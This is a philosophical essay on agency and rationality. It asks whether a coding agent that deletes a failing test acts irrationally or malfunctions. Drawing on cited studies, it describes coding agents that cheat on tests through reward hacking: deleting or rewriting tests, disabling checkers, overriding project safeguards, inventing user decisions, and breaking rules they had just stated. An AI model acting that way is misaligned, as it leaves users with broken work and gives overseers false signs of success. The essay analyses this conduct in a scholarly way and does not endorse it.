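# Definitions of agency, and whether apparently irrational AI decisions can be explained

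## What it means to call a decision irrational

Agency is the exercise of a capacity to act, and an agent is a being or system that has this capacity. Philosophers disagree about what acting requires. Some count anything that makes things happen as an agent, while others count only what can choose among alternatives or do things for reasons. This disagreement had little practical importance for machines until companies began selling AI systems that work through long tasks with little supervision. These systems sometimes do things that an observer can see no good reason for. An observer who calls such a decision irrational is treating the system as an agent, whereas calling it a malfunction does not require this, because any machine can malfunction.

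Software development offers a simple example. A unit test is a short piece of code that runs one part of a program and checks whether the result is what the programmer expects. One test fails because the program has a bug, and the programmer asks a coding agent (a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands) to fix the failure. The agent deletes the test, so nothing fails any more, but the bug is still there.

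Coding agents sometimes delete or weaken tests. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, cite a developer who complained that an assistant "just casually deleted my test file" instead of fixing the bug. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), a study by the research organisation Transluce, used a language model to judge 8,600 real coding sessions against a written rubric. In 1.9% of the sessions that came from a public dataset, the agent weakened tests or reviews without permission, either blatantly or with serious consequences.

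### Irrational and non-rational

The philosopher Donald Davidson (2004), in *Paradoxes of Irrationality*, described irrationality as "a failure within the house of reason", a rational process or state that has gone wrong. On this view, only a creature that can reason can be irrational. A rock that falls on a parked car is non-rational, meaning neither rational nor irrational. It has no aims or beliefs, so the standards of good reasoning do not apply to it.

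Calling a product a "coding agent" does not settle which side of that line the deletion falls on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* notes a very broad sense of the word in which any two things that interact causally act on each other. The rock is an agent in that sense, so the sense is too broad to support a charge of irrationality. The more usual sense ties agency to intentional action, meaning something done on purpose that the agent's aims and beliefs make sense of. The deletion can fit or clash with a coding agent's aims and beliefs only if the agent has them, or states near enough to them. Otherwise, the deletion is a defect, like a printer's paper jam. Any use of "goal" or "belief" for a coding agent is therefore conditional on its having such states.

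### Three standards of rationality

Instrumental rationality is taking suitable means to one's own goals, whatever they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives the example of a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows that pressing a certain button will start one. Pressing it is the suitable means to his goal, so by the instrumental standard alone he makes no mistake.

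Structural rationality is consistency among one's own beliefs, preferences and intentions. Kiesewetter and Worsnip, in *Structural Rationality*, use the example of Ali, who believes that he is Superman, that Superman can fly, and that he himself cannot fly. Preferring A to B, B to C and yet C to A is another instance, and so, on most accounts, is believing that one ought to do something while not intending to do it. An observer can spot this kind of failure without knowing anything about the person's situation. Someone who intends to go to medical school, believes that she must take the entrance exam to get there, and does not intend to take it is incoherent whatever her chances of becoming a doctor. (She also fails instrumentally. The standards overlap.)

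Epistemic rationality is believing what one's evidence supports. Someone who believes in astrology may have consistent beliefs and still be epistemically irrational, because the evidence is against astrology.

A decision can meet one standard of rationality and fail another. The encyclopedia's entry on instrumental rationality describes a woman who wants a gin and tonic and reaches for a bottle that she believes contains gin but actually contains petrol. Her intention to mix the drink is coherent with her goal and her belief, but mixing petrol with tonic won't make a gin and tonic. She may also fail epistemically, depending on whether she had a chance to smell the bottle, a detail the example omits.

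Deleting the test can likewise be rational in one sense and irrational in another. If the agent's one goal is a test run without failures, deleting the test achieves it quickly and with certainty, so the deletion is instrumentally rational. But if the agent had just written that it ought to leave the tests alone, and that sentence expresses a judgement, then the agent acted against its own judgement and the deletion is structurally irrational. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports agents that reasoned that they should not disable tests and then disabled them. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes similar behaviour in agents that had to set up software. Some of them replaced missing dependencies (outside packages that a program needs) with their own substitutes, and some broke rules that they had just quoted. The samples were small, and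 quoting a rule is weaker evidence of incoherence than endorsing it. A smoker who reads out a no-smoking sign and then lights up disobeys the rule but may never have agreed with it.

Whether a decision meets the epistemic standard depends on the evidence the agent had. In the Transluce sessions, agents often claimed that a test was safe to omit because it concerned unrelated files or an error that predated their work, but they seldom checked. An agent that believes this without checking fails the epistemic standard, even if omitting the test would have been sensible had the belief been well founded.

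### How a language model comes to act

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Developers first train it on text. Given a passage, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training program adjusts the values to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Developers then use reinforcement learning, or training by reward. The model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the values again to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

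For coding, the score often comes from tests. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes the usual arrangement. Developers find a bug that programmers have already fixed in a public project, return the project's files to their state before the fix, and give the model a description of the bug. They then run tests that fail on the old files and pass on correctly repaired ones, and they reward the model if its code passes. But code can pass the tests without correctly fixing the bug, and training reinforces whatever earns the reward. Known tricks include deleting tests, writing code that recognises the test inputs, and making the program exit early with a success signal. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for earning high reward without completing the intended task.

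A trained model produces text one token at a time. Software picks each token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The choice usually involves some randomness, so the same request can lead to different results. Many current models write a chain of thought, or working, before they give an answer or take an action. In a coding agent, part of the output consists of commands, such as a short line that deletes a test. The surrounding software runs these commands and returns the results to the model as more text.

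### Whose goals count

Instrumental rationality is relative to an agent's own goals. In the example of the deleted test, the programmer wanted a working program, while the training rewarded passing tests. The agent's own goal, if it has one, might be either of these or something else.

*(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) surveys what computer scientists have meant by a rational agent, finds no unified definition, and argues that language models appear irrational because people judge them by measures that differ from their training goals. A model may be excellent at predicting the next token and still write something that strikes a reader as absurd. The point is fair, but it equates the goal of the training with the goal of the model a little too readily. A reward is a number that the training program computes, and whether the trained network aims at it has to be tested.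 *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports one relevant experiment. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, set up conflicts between human instructions and the preferences of a grading program. OpenAI's model o3 strongly favoured the grader, and increasingly so as training went on. This is evidence about one model and does not necessarily apply to others.

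Whether a system's decision is irrational depends on the system's own goals. A burglar frustrates the householder's aims without being irrational, and an agent that deletes a test may do the same to the programmer. The programmer can still rightly complain that the agent did the wrong thing, or that its developer built a bad product, but neither complaint means that the agent reasoned badly.

### Six explanations of the deleted test

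At least six different things could lie behind the deletion.

1. A fault in the machinery. Some part of the system breaks: an editing tool empties a file when it should save it, say, or a command reaches the wrong folder. The model's own output may have been in perfect order. In one of the Transluce sessions a broken tool gave the agent empty replies in place of the user's answers, and the agent went on to record decisions that the user had never made. The fault explains the empty replies but not the inventions, so a fault can be part of the story without being all of it.

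2. Chance. The random element in picking tokens sent this run down a path that most runs avoid. A sampler that occasionally picks an unlikely token is working as its designers intended, so this is not a fault. Rogero reproduces a table from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which attempts at a single task under the original prompt ended in reward hacking 80% of the time. The other 20% had the same instructions and a different ending. Chance can explain why one run cheated and another did not, but it leaves open why cheating was so likely in the first place.

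3. False or missing information. Kiesewetter and Worsnip discuss the case of Lois, who has a piece of fish in front of her that contains salmonella. She does not know this, and eating the fish does not make her irrational. An agent could likewise delete a test because an outdated note in the project lists it as obsolete. Unclear instructions belong here too. Zhong and colleagues gave models programming tasks with contradictory tests and varied only the wording of the prompt. Under loose wording GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, cheated on as many as 92% of the tasks. Under the strictest wording, which told it to stop and explain any flawed test, it cheated on 1%. The loosest prompt asked for code that followed the specification and also passed every test, which no honest program could do, so some of the cheating may have been a guess about which demand came first. That cannot be the whole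 of it, because a second prompt dropped the demand to pass every test and the rate stayed above 85%.

4. Limited resources. Nobody has unlimited time, memory or attention, and the economist Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, which Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi review, is that people settle for the first option that is good enough. An agent might delete a test because the real repair was beyond its ability or its budget. One agent in the Transluce study weighed fixing all the type errors in a set of test files against switching off the checker, and switched off the checker because it was quicker. Size seems to matter as well. *SpecBench* (2026) measures the gap between success on the tests an agent can see and success on hidden ones, and the upper end of that gap grew by 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. Some of what the benchmark counts as reward hacking,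 such as features that work alone but not together, could simply be the work of an agent out of its depth.

5. A goal other than the intended one. The agent aims at passing tests, and deleting a test serves that aim. Zhong and colleagues built their benchmark to detect this. They altered tests so that each contradicted the written specification, told the models to put the specification first, and counted any pass as cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one set built from real software projects, and it did so despite prompts that the researchers had tuned to discourage cheating. Some models simply rewrote the tests, while others produced objects that claim to be equal to whatever the test compares them with. It is hard to put workarounds of that kind down to a broken part. Yet when the researchers gave models a way to flag a task for human attention and stop, GPT-5's rate on a related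 set fell from 54% to 9%, so whatever goal was at work gave way easily once there was another exit. Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model, changed much less.

6. A good reason that the observer has missed. Tests can be wrong. If the specification says that a function should return 2 and the test demands 3, a competent programmer might well remove the test, and a manager who saw only the deletion would be puzzled. The reason can also lie in what the user wanted. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* mentions an agent that repeatedly overrode a project's safeguards while the user kept asking it for more changes, and the user may have been glad to skip the usual process.

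More than one explanation can apply to the same decision, and it is often hard to tell them apart from a transcript. An agent that deletes a failing test on the grounds that the failure is unrelated to its work may have a good reason or a false belief, depending on whether the failure really is unrelated. The Transluce researchers often could not see the full codebase, so they had to leave most such cases as ambiguous.

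The question "malfunction or inaccessible reasoning?" therefore covers only two of the six explanations. Malfunction, in its ordinary sense, is a fault in the machinery. Inaccessible reasoning is an extreme case of a good reason that the observer has missed. Not every missed reason is inaccessible, since anyone who reads the specification can follow the reason for removing a wrong test. The question leaves out chance, bad information, limited resources and an unintended goal. "Malfunction" could be stretched to include these four by applying it to everything the programmer did not want, but a developer who heard the word would then no longer know what to repair. For example, a patch can fix a broken tool, but it will not help with an agent that has learned to aim at passing tests, which needs different training.

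## Agency as making things happen

On the broadest view of agency, an agent is anything that makes things happen. Alvarez and Hyman (1998) defend this view in *Agents and their Actions*. By their definition, acid is an agent because it dissolves zinc. Ordinary English fits this definition, since people speak of cleaning agents and say that oxygen rusts iron. The psychologist Albert Bandura (2001) defined an agent more narrowly, as one who makes things happen intentionally. The coding agent that deleted the failing test made something happen, so it is an agent in the broad sense. Whether it is one in Bandura's sense depends on what acting intentionally requires beyond causing something.

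Some philosophers deny that acid acts at all. Richard Taylor (1966) distinguished self-movers, which act, from passive things, which are acted on, and he pointed out that it is never up to a volume of acid whether it dissolves a lump of zinc. Alvarez and Hyman agree that the acid cannot choose whether to exercise its power to dissolve zinc, but they argue that it still acts because it has that power and exercises it. They add that the same boxer is active when he lands a punch and passive when he takes one, so the distinction applies to particular transactions, not to kinds of things. The man who drops the zinc into the acid differs from the acid because he can choose whether to do it, and can choose for a reason. Their view seems right about the word "agent", though a charge of irrationality still requires the narrower notion of an agent as something that can choose for a reason.

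### Intentional under a description

The usual account of the narrower notion comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) and Donald Davidson's essays from 1963 onwards. Neither philosopher set out to define agency itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, Anscombe's book does not use the word "agency", and Davidson always assumed that agency is essentially intentional action.

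An example from the 1963 essay, which Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, reprinted, has become standard. A man comes home and flips a switch. He thereby turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a burglar. On Davidson's view the man has done one thing, which has four descriptions. It is intentional under the description "turning on the light" but not under the description "alerting the burglar". An event is an action if it is intentional under at least one description, so alerting the burglar is something the man did, though not on purpose. Had he tripped and fallen against the switch, no description would have made the event intentional, and he would not have acted. (Alvin Goldman counted several actions here instead of one, with the intentional ones generating the rest. The disagreement makes little difference, because on both views unintentional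 actions depend on intentional ones.)

*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) summarises Anscombe's view that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for the agent's reasons. The man can say why he turned on the light. If someone asks why he alerted the burglar, he can only reply that he did not know he was doing so.

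Davidson analysed a reason into two parts, a "pro attitude" towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. A man who flips a switch to turn on the light wants the light on and believes that flipping the switch will do it. Pro attitudes include moral principles, long-standing goals and passing whims. Davidson imagines a man who has a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint but never thinks it worth doing. If he drinks the paint, he does so for a reason that makes the action intelligible but not sensible, so on this account an intentional action can be irrational.

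The deletion of the test can also be described in several ways. The coding agent ran a command, removed a file, cleared an error report and hid a bug from the programmer. If it has aims and beliefs, it may have removed the file intentionally without intentionally hiding the bug. A programmer who accuses it of deception is claiming that it hid the bug intentionally, and evidence about the other descriptions does not establish that.

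### Reasons as causes

Around 1963, many philosophers thought that reasons could not cause anything. *Reasons, actions, and the will* gives the example "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude". On this view, the sentence does not cite the decision as a cause of the kneeling. Followers of Wittgenstein held that it places the kneeling in a pattern that makes sense of it.

Davidson replied that a person can have a reason for an action, and perform the action, without acting for that reason. A driver approaching a turn might raise his arm to wave to a friend, even though he knows that he ought to signal and that raising an arm is the way to do it. If he had been signalling, the rules and circumstances would have been the same, but he would have raised his arm *because* he wanted to signal. Davidson argued that this "because" is best understood as causal. Likewise, a coding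 agent might have a good reason to remove a test, because the test contradicts the specification, yet remove it only to clear the error. The good reason would then justify the deletion but not explain it.

These ideas lead to the causal theory of action, which holds that an event is an intentional action if the right mental states cause it in the right way. The right states are those that make the action reasonable from the agent's point of view, typically a desire for some end and a belief that the action is a means to it. A being is an agent if its internal organisation allows such states to cause such events. Many philosophers, following Michael Bratman (1987), now add intentions as a third kind of state, because desires and beliefs alone do not seem to explain how people make plans and stick to them.

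The theory does not require conscious deliberation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Davidson's example of someone who adds a spice to a stew to improve the taste. The cook need not have consciously gone through the reasoning, as long as he would have reasoned that way if he had been aware of his attitudes. By the same standard, a language model that acts without writing a chain of thought might still act for a reason.

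Suitable desires and beliefs also do not always lead to action. Paul Churchland proposed a law that if an agent wants something, knows the best way to get it, is able to act in that way and has no overriding want, then the agent will act in that way. Davidson objected that the agent might never put the want and the belief together. For example, someone who wants to catch a train and knows that it leaves at nine may sit reading until five past.

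### "In the right way"

A man shoots at an enemy and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. Davidson takes the case from Daniel Bennett. The man wanted his enemy dead, believed that firing would kill him and fired, and the enemy died as a result. Yet it is hard to say that the man killed him intentionally. The encyclopedia's entry on agency describes a similar case in which a man driving to his uncle's house to murder him accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle.

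Philosophers call such sequences deviant causal chains. In these two cases the man does something on purpose (he fires a gun, he drives a car), and the chain becomes deviant afterwards. David Armstrong suggested requiring that the events follow, at least roughly, the route the agent had in mind. The gunman's plan included a bullet and a wound but not the pigs. Davidson was unsure whether this requirement would work, and thought another kind of case posed a worse problem.

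A climber is holding a companion on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. This desire and belief so unnerve him that his hands shake, his grip loosens and his companion falls. The desire and belief would have made letting go reasonable from his point of view, and they caused his grip to loosen, but he did not let go intentionally. On the usual diagnosis, he did not act at all. Armstrong's remedy does not help, because the causal chain went wrong between the climber's mind and his hands, and what happened outside his body is exactly what he would have planned.

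Requiring the climber to have formed an intention is not enough, because the intention might unnerve him too. Excluding nervousness would rule out this case but not a similar one in which the thought makes him faint. The theory cannot simply require that he control his hands, because control over one's movements is a large part of what it was meant to explain. Davidson despaired of spelling out the right way for mental states to cause an action, and suggested that the theory gives only necessary conditions for agency. Goldman regarded the missing detail as a matter for empirical research.

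Christopher Peacocke (1979) and John Bishop (1989) tried to supply it by requiring, roughly, that the movement be sensitive to the details of the intention. Someone who lets go on purpose could have opened his hands more slowly, or opened only the left one, if he had intended to. The climber's shaking would not have followed such changes in intention. This requirement handles the climber well, but odd cases remain. Suppose a surgeon reads a paralysed climber's intentions from his brain and moves the climber's fingers to match. The fingers follow the intentions closely, but one may doubt whether the climber is moving them. The sensitivity requirement still looks like the most promising repair, partly because an experimenter can sometimes check it by changing the intention and observing the movement.

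Software could produce a case like the climber's. Suppose a coding agent aims to clear an error, and its reasoning mentions a command that would do so by deleting the test. While the agent is still weighing the idea, the surrounding software mistakes the command for an instruction and runs it. The aim and the belief caused the deletion, and a transcript would show all three in the expected order, but the deletion was no more intentional than the climber's letting go. A useful check is whether deciding against the deletion would have prevented it. Here it would not have, because the command ran before the agent decided anything.

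### The agent as the cause

Other philosophers think it is a mistake to search for the right mental event, because the agent causes the action. Thomas Reid held a view of this kind in the eighteenth century, and Roderick Chisholm revived it in the twentieth. On their view, the agent is a person who persists through time, and causation by persons does not reduce to causation by events inside them. O'Connor (1995), in *Agent causation*, describes people as "not wholly moved movers", meaning that other things can influence them without fully determining what they do.

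On this view, the climber's nerves loosened his grip, not the climber himself. This tells us little without an account of what it takes for *him* to do something, and critics complain that agent causation does not give one. C. D. Broad raised a difficulty about timing. A person exists all morning, so the fact that he is the cause does not explain why he raised his arm at noon rather than at eleven. If something changed in him at noon, that change looks like the cause.

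Alvarez and Hyman, who favour a modified form of agent causation, raise another objection to the traditional version, in which an action is an event that the agent causes. If causing that event is itself an action, the agent must also cause the causing, and so on without end. If it is not, the theory needs some other way to tell which causings are actions. Alvarez and Hyman propose that agents cause the results of their actions, not the actions themselves. When someone raises an arm, the result is that the arm goes up, and the action is the person's causing it to go up.

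This stops the regress, but it applies to acid as well as to people. Reid, by contrast, saw no good reason to ascribe active power to anything inanimate, and Chisholm treated causation among inanimate objects as a relation between events or states of affairs. Whether a coding agent counts as an agent cause therefore depends on the version of the theory. It is hard to see what observation of the software could show that it had the power Reid and Chisholm reserved for persons.

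David Velleman (1992) rejected irreducible agent causation but still thought that the causal theory leaves the agent out. He started from Harry Frankfurt's observation that people can reject their own motives. An addict may take a drug because he craves it while wishing that the craving did not move him. Velleman argued that if a person can disown any motive, then motives can cause an action without the person taking part, and the theory captures at best defective actions. He looked for a motive that no agent could disown and that could play the agent's role, and proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons.

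Alfred Mele (2003) answered that no desire can be the agent, because agents deliberate and decide and desires do neither. He also thought that the addict does participate in his own action, though badly. Mele's reply is more useful for a theory of irrationality. Taking a drug against one's own better judgement is a textbook case of irrational action, and calling it irrational makes sense only if the addict is the one who acted. Velleman could agree, since he called such actions defective without denying that they are actions.

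### Causes that make a difference

Another worry about the causal theory is that if a pattern in the physical machinery is sufficient to produce an action, a desire or goal may seem to have no causal role. Some exact pattern of activity in the climber's brain caused his muscles to relax. In a coding agent, some exact pattern of numbers inside the network made the deletion command likely.

Christian List and Peter Menzies (2009) answered with an account of causation as difference-making. A factor F makes a difference to an outcome G when two counterfactuals (statements about what would happen in other circumstances) are both true:

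1. If F were present, G would be present.
2. If F were absent, G would be absent.

On a common reading, the first is automatically true whenever F and G both actually occur, because no situation is closer to the actual one than itself. List and Menzies relaxed this reading, so that G must also occur in other very similar situations where F occurs.

They illustrated the account with a pigeon trained to peck at red things and nothing else. It pecks at a crimson target. The target's being red passes both tests. Its being crimson passes only the first, because if the target had not been crimson, it might well have been scarlet, and the pigeon would have pecked at that too. So the less specific property makes the difference. The same can hold for a person's intention to raise an arm. If the exact brain pattern had been slightly different, the person would probably have had the same intention and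 raised the arm anyway, but without the intention, the arm would have stayed down.

A coding agent's goal could be a difference-maker in the same sense, provided that many slightly different patterns in the network amount to the same goal and lead to the same deletion. Because software picks tokens partly at random, the counterfactuals would have to be about the probability of deletion. Experiments could in principle test them, but it is difficult to change only the goal. When Zhong and colleagues gave models a way to flag a task and stop, GPT-5 cheated far less often. The lack of an exit therefore made a difference, but the result does not show whether a goal inside the model did too.

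The account has a familiar weakness with backup causes. If a second program would have deleted the test a moment later, the test would have disappeared even without the coding agent, so the second counterfactual is false even though the agent caused the deletion. Difference-making is also too common to define agency by itself, since the oxygen in a room makes a difference to whether a match lights. Still, List and Menzies give a reason not to dismiss goals and intentions as causes merely because a physical description of the same system exists.

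### Agency without beliefs

Many living things seem to act without anything as elaborate as a belief. Kim Sterelny has argued that biologists can sometimes explain behavior as well with drives as with desires. Drives are simpler mechanisms that need not represent a goal. A defender of the causal theory can accept this and treat the theory as an account of one kind of agency among several.

Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde (2009) proposed a minimal kind of agency. In Fourie's account of the proposal, an agent must meet three conditions. It must separate itself from its surroundings, so that its boundary does not depend on an observer. Its norms must come from its own conditions of existence. And it must actively regulate its exchange with the environment. A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets all three because it builds and maintains its own membrane, will die without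 food, and adjusts its movement to find some. Its goal is to go on existing, and it can have this goal without representing it.

By this standard, even bacteria are agents but artificial systems are not, because these philosophers tie the second condition to metabolism. Barandiaran and Almendros later concluded that current large language models are not agents either. Engineers decide what counts as part of a coding agent (the network alone, say, or the network and its tools), and nothing the agent does in a coding session rebuilds its own parts.

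Agency is less closely tied to survival than supporters of the proposal suggest. They think a system with nothing at stake can only have goals that belong to someone else, which is a serious reason for the proposal. But people pursue many goals that don't help them survive, and some die for them. A robot that searched for a socket whenever its battery ran low would have something at stake, yet it would fail the metabolic requirement.

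Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders (2004) proposed three criteria for agency that require neither mental states nor metabolism. A system is interactive if it and its environment can act on each other. It is autonomous if it can change its own state without directly responding to something outside it, and adaptable if its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state. Whether a system meets the criteria depends on the level at which it is described. A program that improves at a game looks adaptable to an opponent who sees only its moves, but an engineer who reads the code may see a fixed procedure that updates a table.

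In later work, Floridi described AI as agency without intelligence, meaning that AI systems interact with the world and complete tasks successfully without understanding what they are doing. If he is right, deleting the test was an act, but the system had no understanding or judgement that could have been unreasonable.

### Seven capacities and three machines

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, doubt that there is a single line to draw. They treat agency as a profile made up of seven capacities, each of which comes in degrees:

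1. Representation: detecting and representing the environment, one's own state and the available behaviours.
2. Goal-directedness: having goals or values and using internal resources to pursue them.
3. Expectation: combining the first two to assign an expected value to each available behaviour.
4. Decision-making: selecting and starting a behaviour on the basis of expected value or some other criterion.
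5. Planning and self-monitoring: forming and carrying out sequences of actions over time.
6. Learning: noticing when results differ from expectations and revising the expectations.
7. Autonomy: exercising the other six without outside control.

A motion-sensitive light switch, which has one fixed response to one stimulus, is barely an agent. A sponge larva has only a precursor of a nervous system and cannot plan, but it can swim towards light, dodge immediate threats and find a place on a reef to settle. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room has similarly little agency. Chai and Railton call both the larva and the vacuum cleaner limited agents, unlike a grain of sand that a current carries along the same path as the larva. Systems that only classify images are not agents, because they take no actions. Language-model agents have much more agency, although people still supply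 most of their final goals and leave them to work out the intermediate steps.

This account usefully shows what a given system lacks. It also makes some odd decisions easier to describe, since a system with strong planning and weak self-monitoring may carry out a bad plan competently. But we cannot tell from a profile whether the states behind it are beliefs and desires or only have similar effects.

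In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle reject the idea that agency is something a system has in some amount. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they argue that agency is a status people attribute to one another and to things, and that the attribution varies with the observer and the setting. They also warn that companies have an interest in calling their products agents, because blame can then fall on the product. That warning is fair whatever agency turns out to be, but the proposal is less helpful here as a theory of agency. Two programmers might disagree about whether to treat the coding agent as responsible for the deletion without settling whether its working contained a contradiction or what caused it to run the command.

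Applied to a thermostat, a chess program and a language-model agent, the accounts give different verdicts.

| Account | Thermostat | Chess program | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making things happen (Alvarez and Hyman) | Agent: it turns on the heating | Agent: it changes the position | Agent: its commands change files |
| Causal theory (Davidson) | No: too simple to have beliefs | Doubtful: it evaluates positions but may not want to win | Only if it has states that work as beliefs and desires |
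| Agent causation (Reid, Chisholm) | No | No | No, if it counts as inanimate |
| Difference-making (List and Menzies) | Its setting makes a difference to the heating | Its evaluation makes a difference to the move | A goal may make a difference to the command |
| Minimal agency (Barandiaran and colleagues) | No | No | No |
| Floridi and Sanders's criteria | Interactive only | Interactive, and autonomous while it calculates; adaptable if it learns | Interactive and autonomous; adaptable at some levels of description |
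| Seven capacities (Chai and Railton) | Very low profile | High on expectation and decision-making, within one game | High on most, with goals mostly from outside |

The scores in the chess column depend on the program. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system that Chai and Railton discuss, learned by playing against itself and developed its own way of evaluating positions. An older program with hand-written rules does not change how it plays with experience, so it is not adaptable and scores nothing for learning.

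Whether language-model agents count as agents under the causal theory matters most for a charge of irrationality, and the answer depends on whether they have the required mental states. As Fourie reports, List defines an intentional agent as something that represents how things are and how it would like them to be, and can act on both kinds of representation. List thinks that electronic hardware could support all of this. Most defenders of the causal theory would add that these states must really exist inside the system, whereas Daniel Dennett would require only that ascribing them predicts the system's behaviour well. Davidson himself thought that only humans have beliefs and desires, because having them requires linguistic competence. In 1982 he had no need to consider a machine that produces fluent language but whose other mental capacities are in doubt.

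## Agency as choosing among alternatives

Many philosophers think that having alternatives separates agents, such as the man who dropped the zinc into the acid, from everything else, such as the acid. On their view, an agent has two-way powers, which it can use or not use when the conditions are right. For example, a healthy person in a chair can stand up or stay seated. Water's power to dissolve copper sulphate is only one-way, because the copper sulphate dissolves whenever the conditions are right.

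If agency requires two-way powers, the coding agent that deleted the failing test was an agent only if it could have left the test alone. Other runs of the same model may well leave it alone, but philosophers disagree about what "could have" means, so those runs do not establish that this agent could have done the same.

### The power to act or refrain

According to the *Introduction* (2026) to a special issue on two-way powers, Plato was the first Western philosopher to discuss them. In *Hippias Minor*, Socrates argues that only an expert in arithmetic can lie about it, so the same skill produces both truths and falsehoods. Aristotle's example was medicine. A physician who understands health also understands sickness and can bring about either, whereas fire can only heat. Aristotle saw that medical skill cannot work as fire does. Fire heats wax whenever the wax is near and nothing interferes,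 but if medical skill took effect whenever a patient was near, the physician would heal and harm the patient at once. He concluded that something else, desire or choice, must determine which happens.

Medieval philosophers applied the idea to the will and argued about whether the will must follow a person's judgement. Suppose the apostle Peter concludes, out of fear, that denying Christ is the best thing to do, all things considered. Intellectualists held that he must then choose to deny him. Voluntarists such as John Duns Scotus held that he could still choose not to. On the intellectualist view, a person can judge badly but can never be irrational by choosing against their own judgement. Some coding agents have reasoned that they should not disable tests and then disabled them. If they made judgements and choices at all, they fit the voluntarist view better.

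Anthony Kenny (1975) explained the relevant kind of possibility as ability plus opportunity. Roughly, abilities are internal to the agent and opportunities are external. Alvarez (2013) builds on this in *Agency and Two-way Powers*. Someone who knows how to cook omelettes still has the ability when there are no eggs, but she lacks the opportunity. When she has both, it is up to her whether she cooks one. Hearing is different because, if there is a sound and her ears work, she will hear it whatever she chooses. Similarly, a coding agent that usually succeeds at a certain kind of repair has the ability to make it, and has the opportunity if it can edit the right files before its budget runs out.

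In *Agency as a Two-Way Power*, Steward (2020) argues for a stricter condition, that agents settle what happens. When an agent acts, events could go either way, and the agent makes them go one way. Both outcomes must be possible even given everything that came before, including the agent's brain and motives. On this view, agency is incompatible with determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future. If earlier causes had made it inevitable that someone would stand up, Steward thinks, that person would have nothing left to settle. Settling does not require deliberation. Clarke notes in *Agency and Incompatibilism* that Steward's view covers cows and spiders as well as people, and that if she is right, none of them could act in a deterministic world.

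Kim Frost argues that two-way powers may not be a distinct kind of power. If a single description covers everything that a two-way power is a power to do, then it is really a one-way power, and if no single description does, it is two one-way powers. Steward replies that "two-way" refers to the ways events can go. The power to sing shows itself only in singing, but a singer who has the opportunity may either sing or not sing. This answers Frost, but it depends on the claim that both outcomes are possible given exactly the same earlier conditions, which a determinist denies.

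A mother whose children are in a burning house may seem to have no alternative to running in. Alvarez points out that she would stay outside if someone told her that running in would make her children more likely to die. So she had the ability to stay outside and lacked only a motive. An objector may say that she could not have stayed outside *given the motives she had*. Alvarez answers that this confuses having an ability with having a reason to use it.

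Coding agents can often refrain by the same test. In the experiments by Zhong and colleagues, GPT-5 almost stopped cheating once the instructions were strict, so it was able not to cheat. But a thermostat would also have left the heating off if the room had been warmer. Alvarez would say that the thermostat's behaviour is not up to it, because it does not determine through choice whether the heating comes on. This fairly describes the difference between a thermostat and a person, but it does not help us decide whether a coding agent chooses, because we would need to know that already to apply it.

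### Frankfurt's case

Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, argued against the principle that people are responsible for an action only if they could have acted differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) explains that if every action requires an alternative, then so does every action for which someone is responsible. A person who was responsible for an action but had no alternative would therefore be a counterexample both to the principle Frankfurt rejected and to the claim that every action requires an alternative.

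In Frankfurt's case, Jones is deciding whether to do something that Black wants him to do. Black would rather not interfere, so he waits. If he sees that Jones is about to decide against it, he will make Jones decide in favour, using a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of Jones's brain. Jones decides in favour for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems just as responsible as he would have been if Black had not been there.

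Frankfurt explains that Black removed the alternative without playing any part in why Jones acted. He makes the same point about coercion. Suppose a man decides to do something, and then someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. The threat excuses him if he panics, forgets his decision and acts out of terror, but not if he acts on his earlier decision, even though he would have given in to the threat.

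Frankfurt allowed that a machine could take Black's place, and a programmer could build one into a coding agent. Suppose monitoring software watches the model and, if the model is about to repair the bug, replaces its output with a command to delete the test. In this run, the model produces the deletion command itself and the monitor does nothing. The test would have been deleted either way, but an engineer who wants to know why it was deleted should examine the model, not the monitor.

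Defenders of alternatives have several replies. Black needs some sign of what Jones is about to decide, and Frankfurt suggested that Jones's face might always twitch before one decision and never before the other. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* sets out the "flicker of freedom" reply, that Jones could have given a different sign and so had an alternative after all. This alternative seems too slight to matter, because the twitch is involuntary and it is hard to see how being able to twitch could make Jones responsible for a decision.

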